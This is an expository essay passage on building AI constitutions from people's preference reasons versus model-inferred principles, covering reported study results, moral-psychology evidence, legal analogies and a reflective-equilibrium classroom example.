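*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One chatbot response asks the user to rephrase this in English, while a longer one politely asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. A person prefers the longer response. A system might conclude that the person likes detail, but the person wrote that the shorter response seemed dismissive.

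Bell and colleagues built a constitution of ten principles from two sources: people's reasons for preferring particular responses, and general statements about how AI should behave. They compared it with ten principles that a language model had inferred from the preferences alone. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the constitution for their own use and ten preferred the inferred principles. Another 50 people rated principles from both lists one at a time, and their approval of the two sets did not differ significantly.

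The two results are compatible, because a person who sees one principle at a time cannot tell what the list lacks. Each principle in the weaker list may sound reasonable even if none mentions safety. People judging single cases can also overlook safety. Only 2.5% of the reasons for preferring a response mentioned it, compared with 10.7% of the general statements. For fairness, the figures were 0.7% and 11.5%. Existing chatbots already avoid most harmful behaviour, so people comparing their responses rarely have cause to object to it.

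The omission affected the trained models too. Bell and colleagues gave 100 requests designed to provoke harmful answers to two versions of a small model, each trained on one of the lists. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of responses from the model trained on the new constitution and 37% from the other. The researchers judged the responses themselves, and the lists differed in more than one way, so the comparison does not show how much the written reasons contributed.

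### Whether to change the principle or the verdict

Irrelevant details can influence how people judge a case, which is the argument for letting principles correct verdicts. Nichols and Knobe describe an experiment in which people who had watched a video of a bully beating up a teenager then judged people in unrelated stories about negligence to be more responsible than viewers of a neutral video did. In another experiment, participants could punish a player who had cheated in a game. They chose harsher penalties if they had already drawn the player's number, even though it told them nothing about who the player was. Few people would defend either difference once they knew about it, and a principle they had agreed on beforehand might have prevented it.

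The opposing view is that people write principles with only some cases in mind, and a new case can show them what they left out. This happened to the developers who revised their criteria while grading outputs. Emotion doesn't always distort judgement, either. Nichols and Knobe also cite studies of people with impaired emotional responses, who sometimes make bizarre moral judgements. If emotions help people recognise what matters, removing the influence of emotion would make verdicts worse.

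*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this disagreement to one in legal theory. Ronald Dworkin held that judges should look for the principles that best justify the existing law, while Cass Sunstein emphasises reasoning by analogy from one case to another. Judges who disagree about principles can still agree on a verdict. But past cases may support several rules equally well, just as a learning system's data may fit several candidate rules. Judges then also have to consider what would be just or sensible.

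Reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls named, gives neither side automatic priority. A person compares their principles with their considered judgements about cases and, where these conflict, revises whichever seems less credible on reflection. The person continues until the principles and judgements fit together. For example, suppose a history class is writing a rule about AI:

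1. The class starts with the principle "Students may not hand in text that an AI wrote."
2. One student has written an essay in Spanish and wants an AI to translate it. The principle forbids this, but the class thinks it should be allowed, because the research and argument are the student's own. The class changes the principle to "An AI may change the wording of an essay but may not supply its argument."
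3. A popular student has been ill and wants an AI to supply the argument for an essay. Most of the class would like to allow this, but the new principle forbids it. When the teacher asks whether they would allow it for a student they disliked, they say no. They decide that sympathy had swayed them, keep the principle, and offer the student more time.
4. The class checks the principle against its earlier verdicts and some new cases, and finds no further conflict.

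The class changed its principle after the translation case and its verdict after the illness case, and could give a reason each time. A learner that treated every verdict as final, or could choose only from an initial list of rules, might have missed the revised principle.

People may reach different results with this method. A Spanish-speaking class learning to write in English might keep the original principle because its students need to practise the wording. Some students in a class might also still believe that illness justifies an exception. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests that constitutions for AI should record such disagreements by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and that people should keep testing and revising the text.
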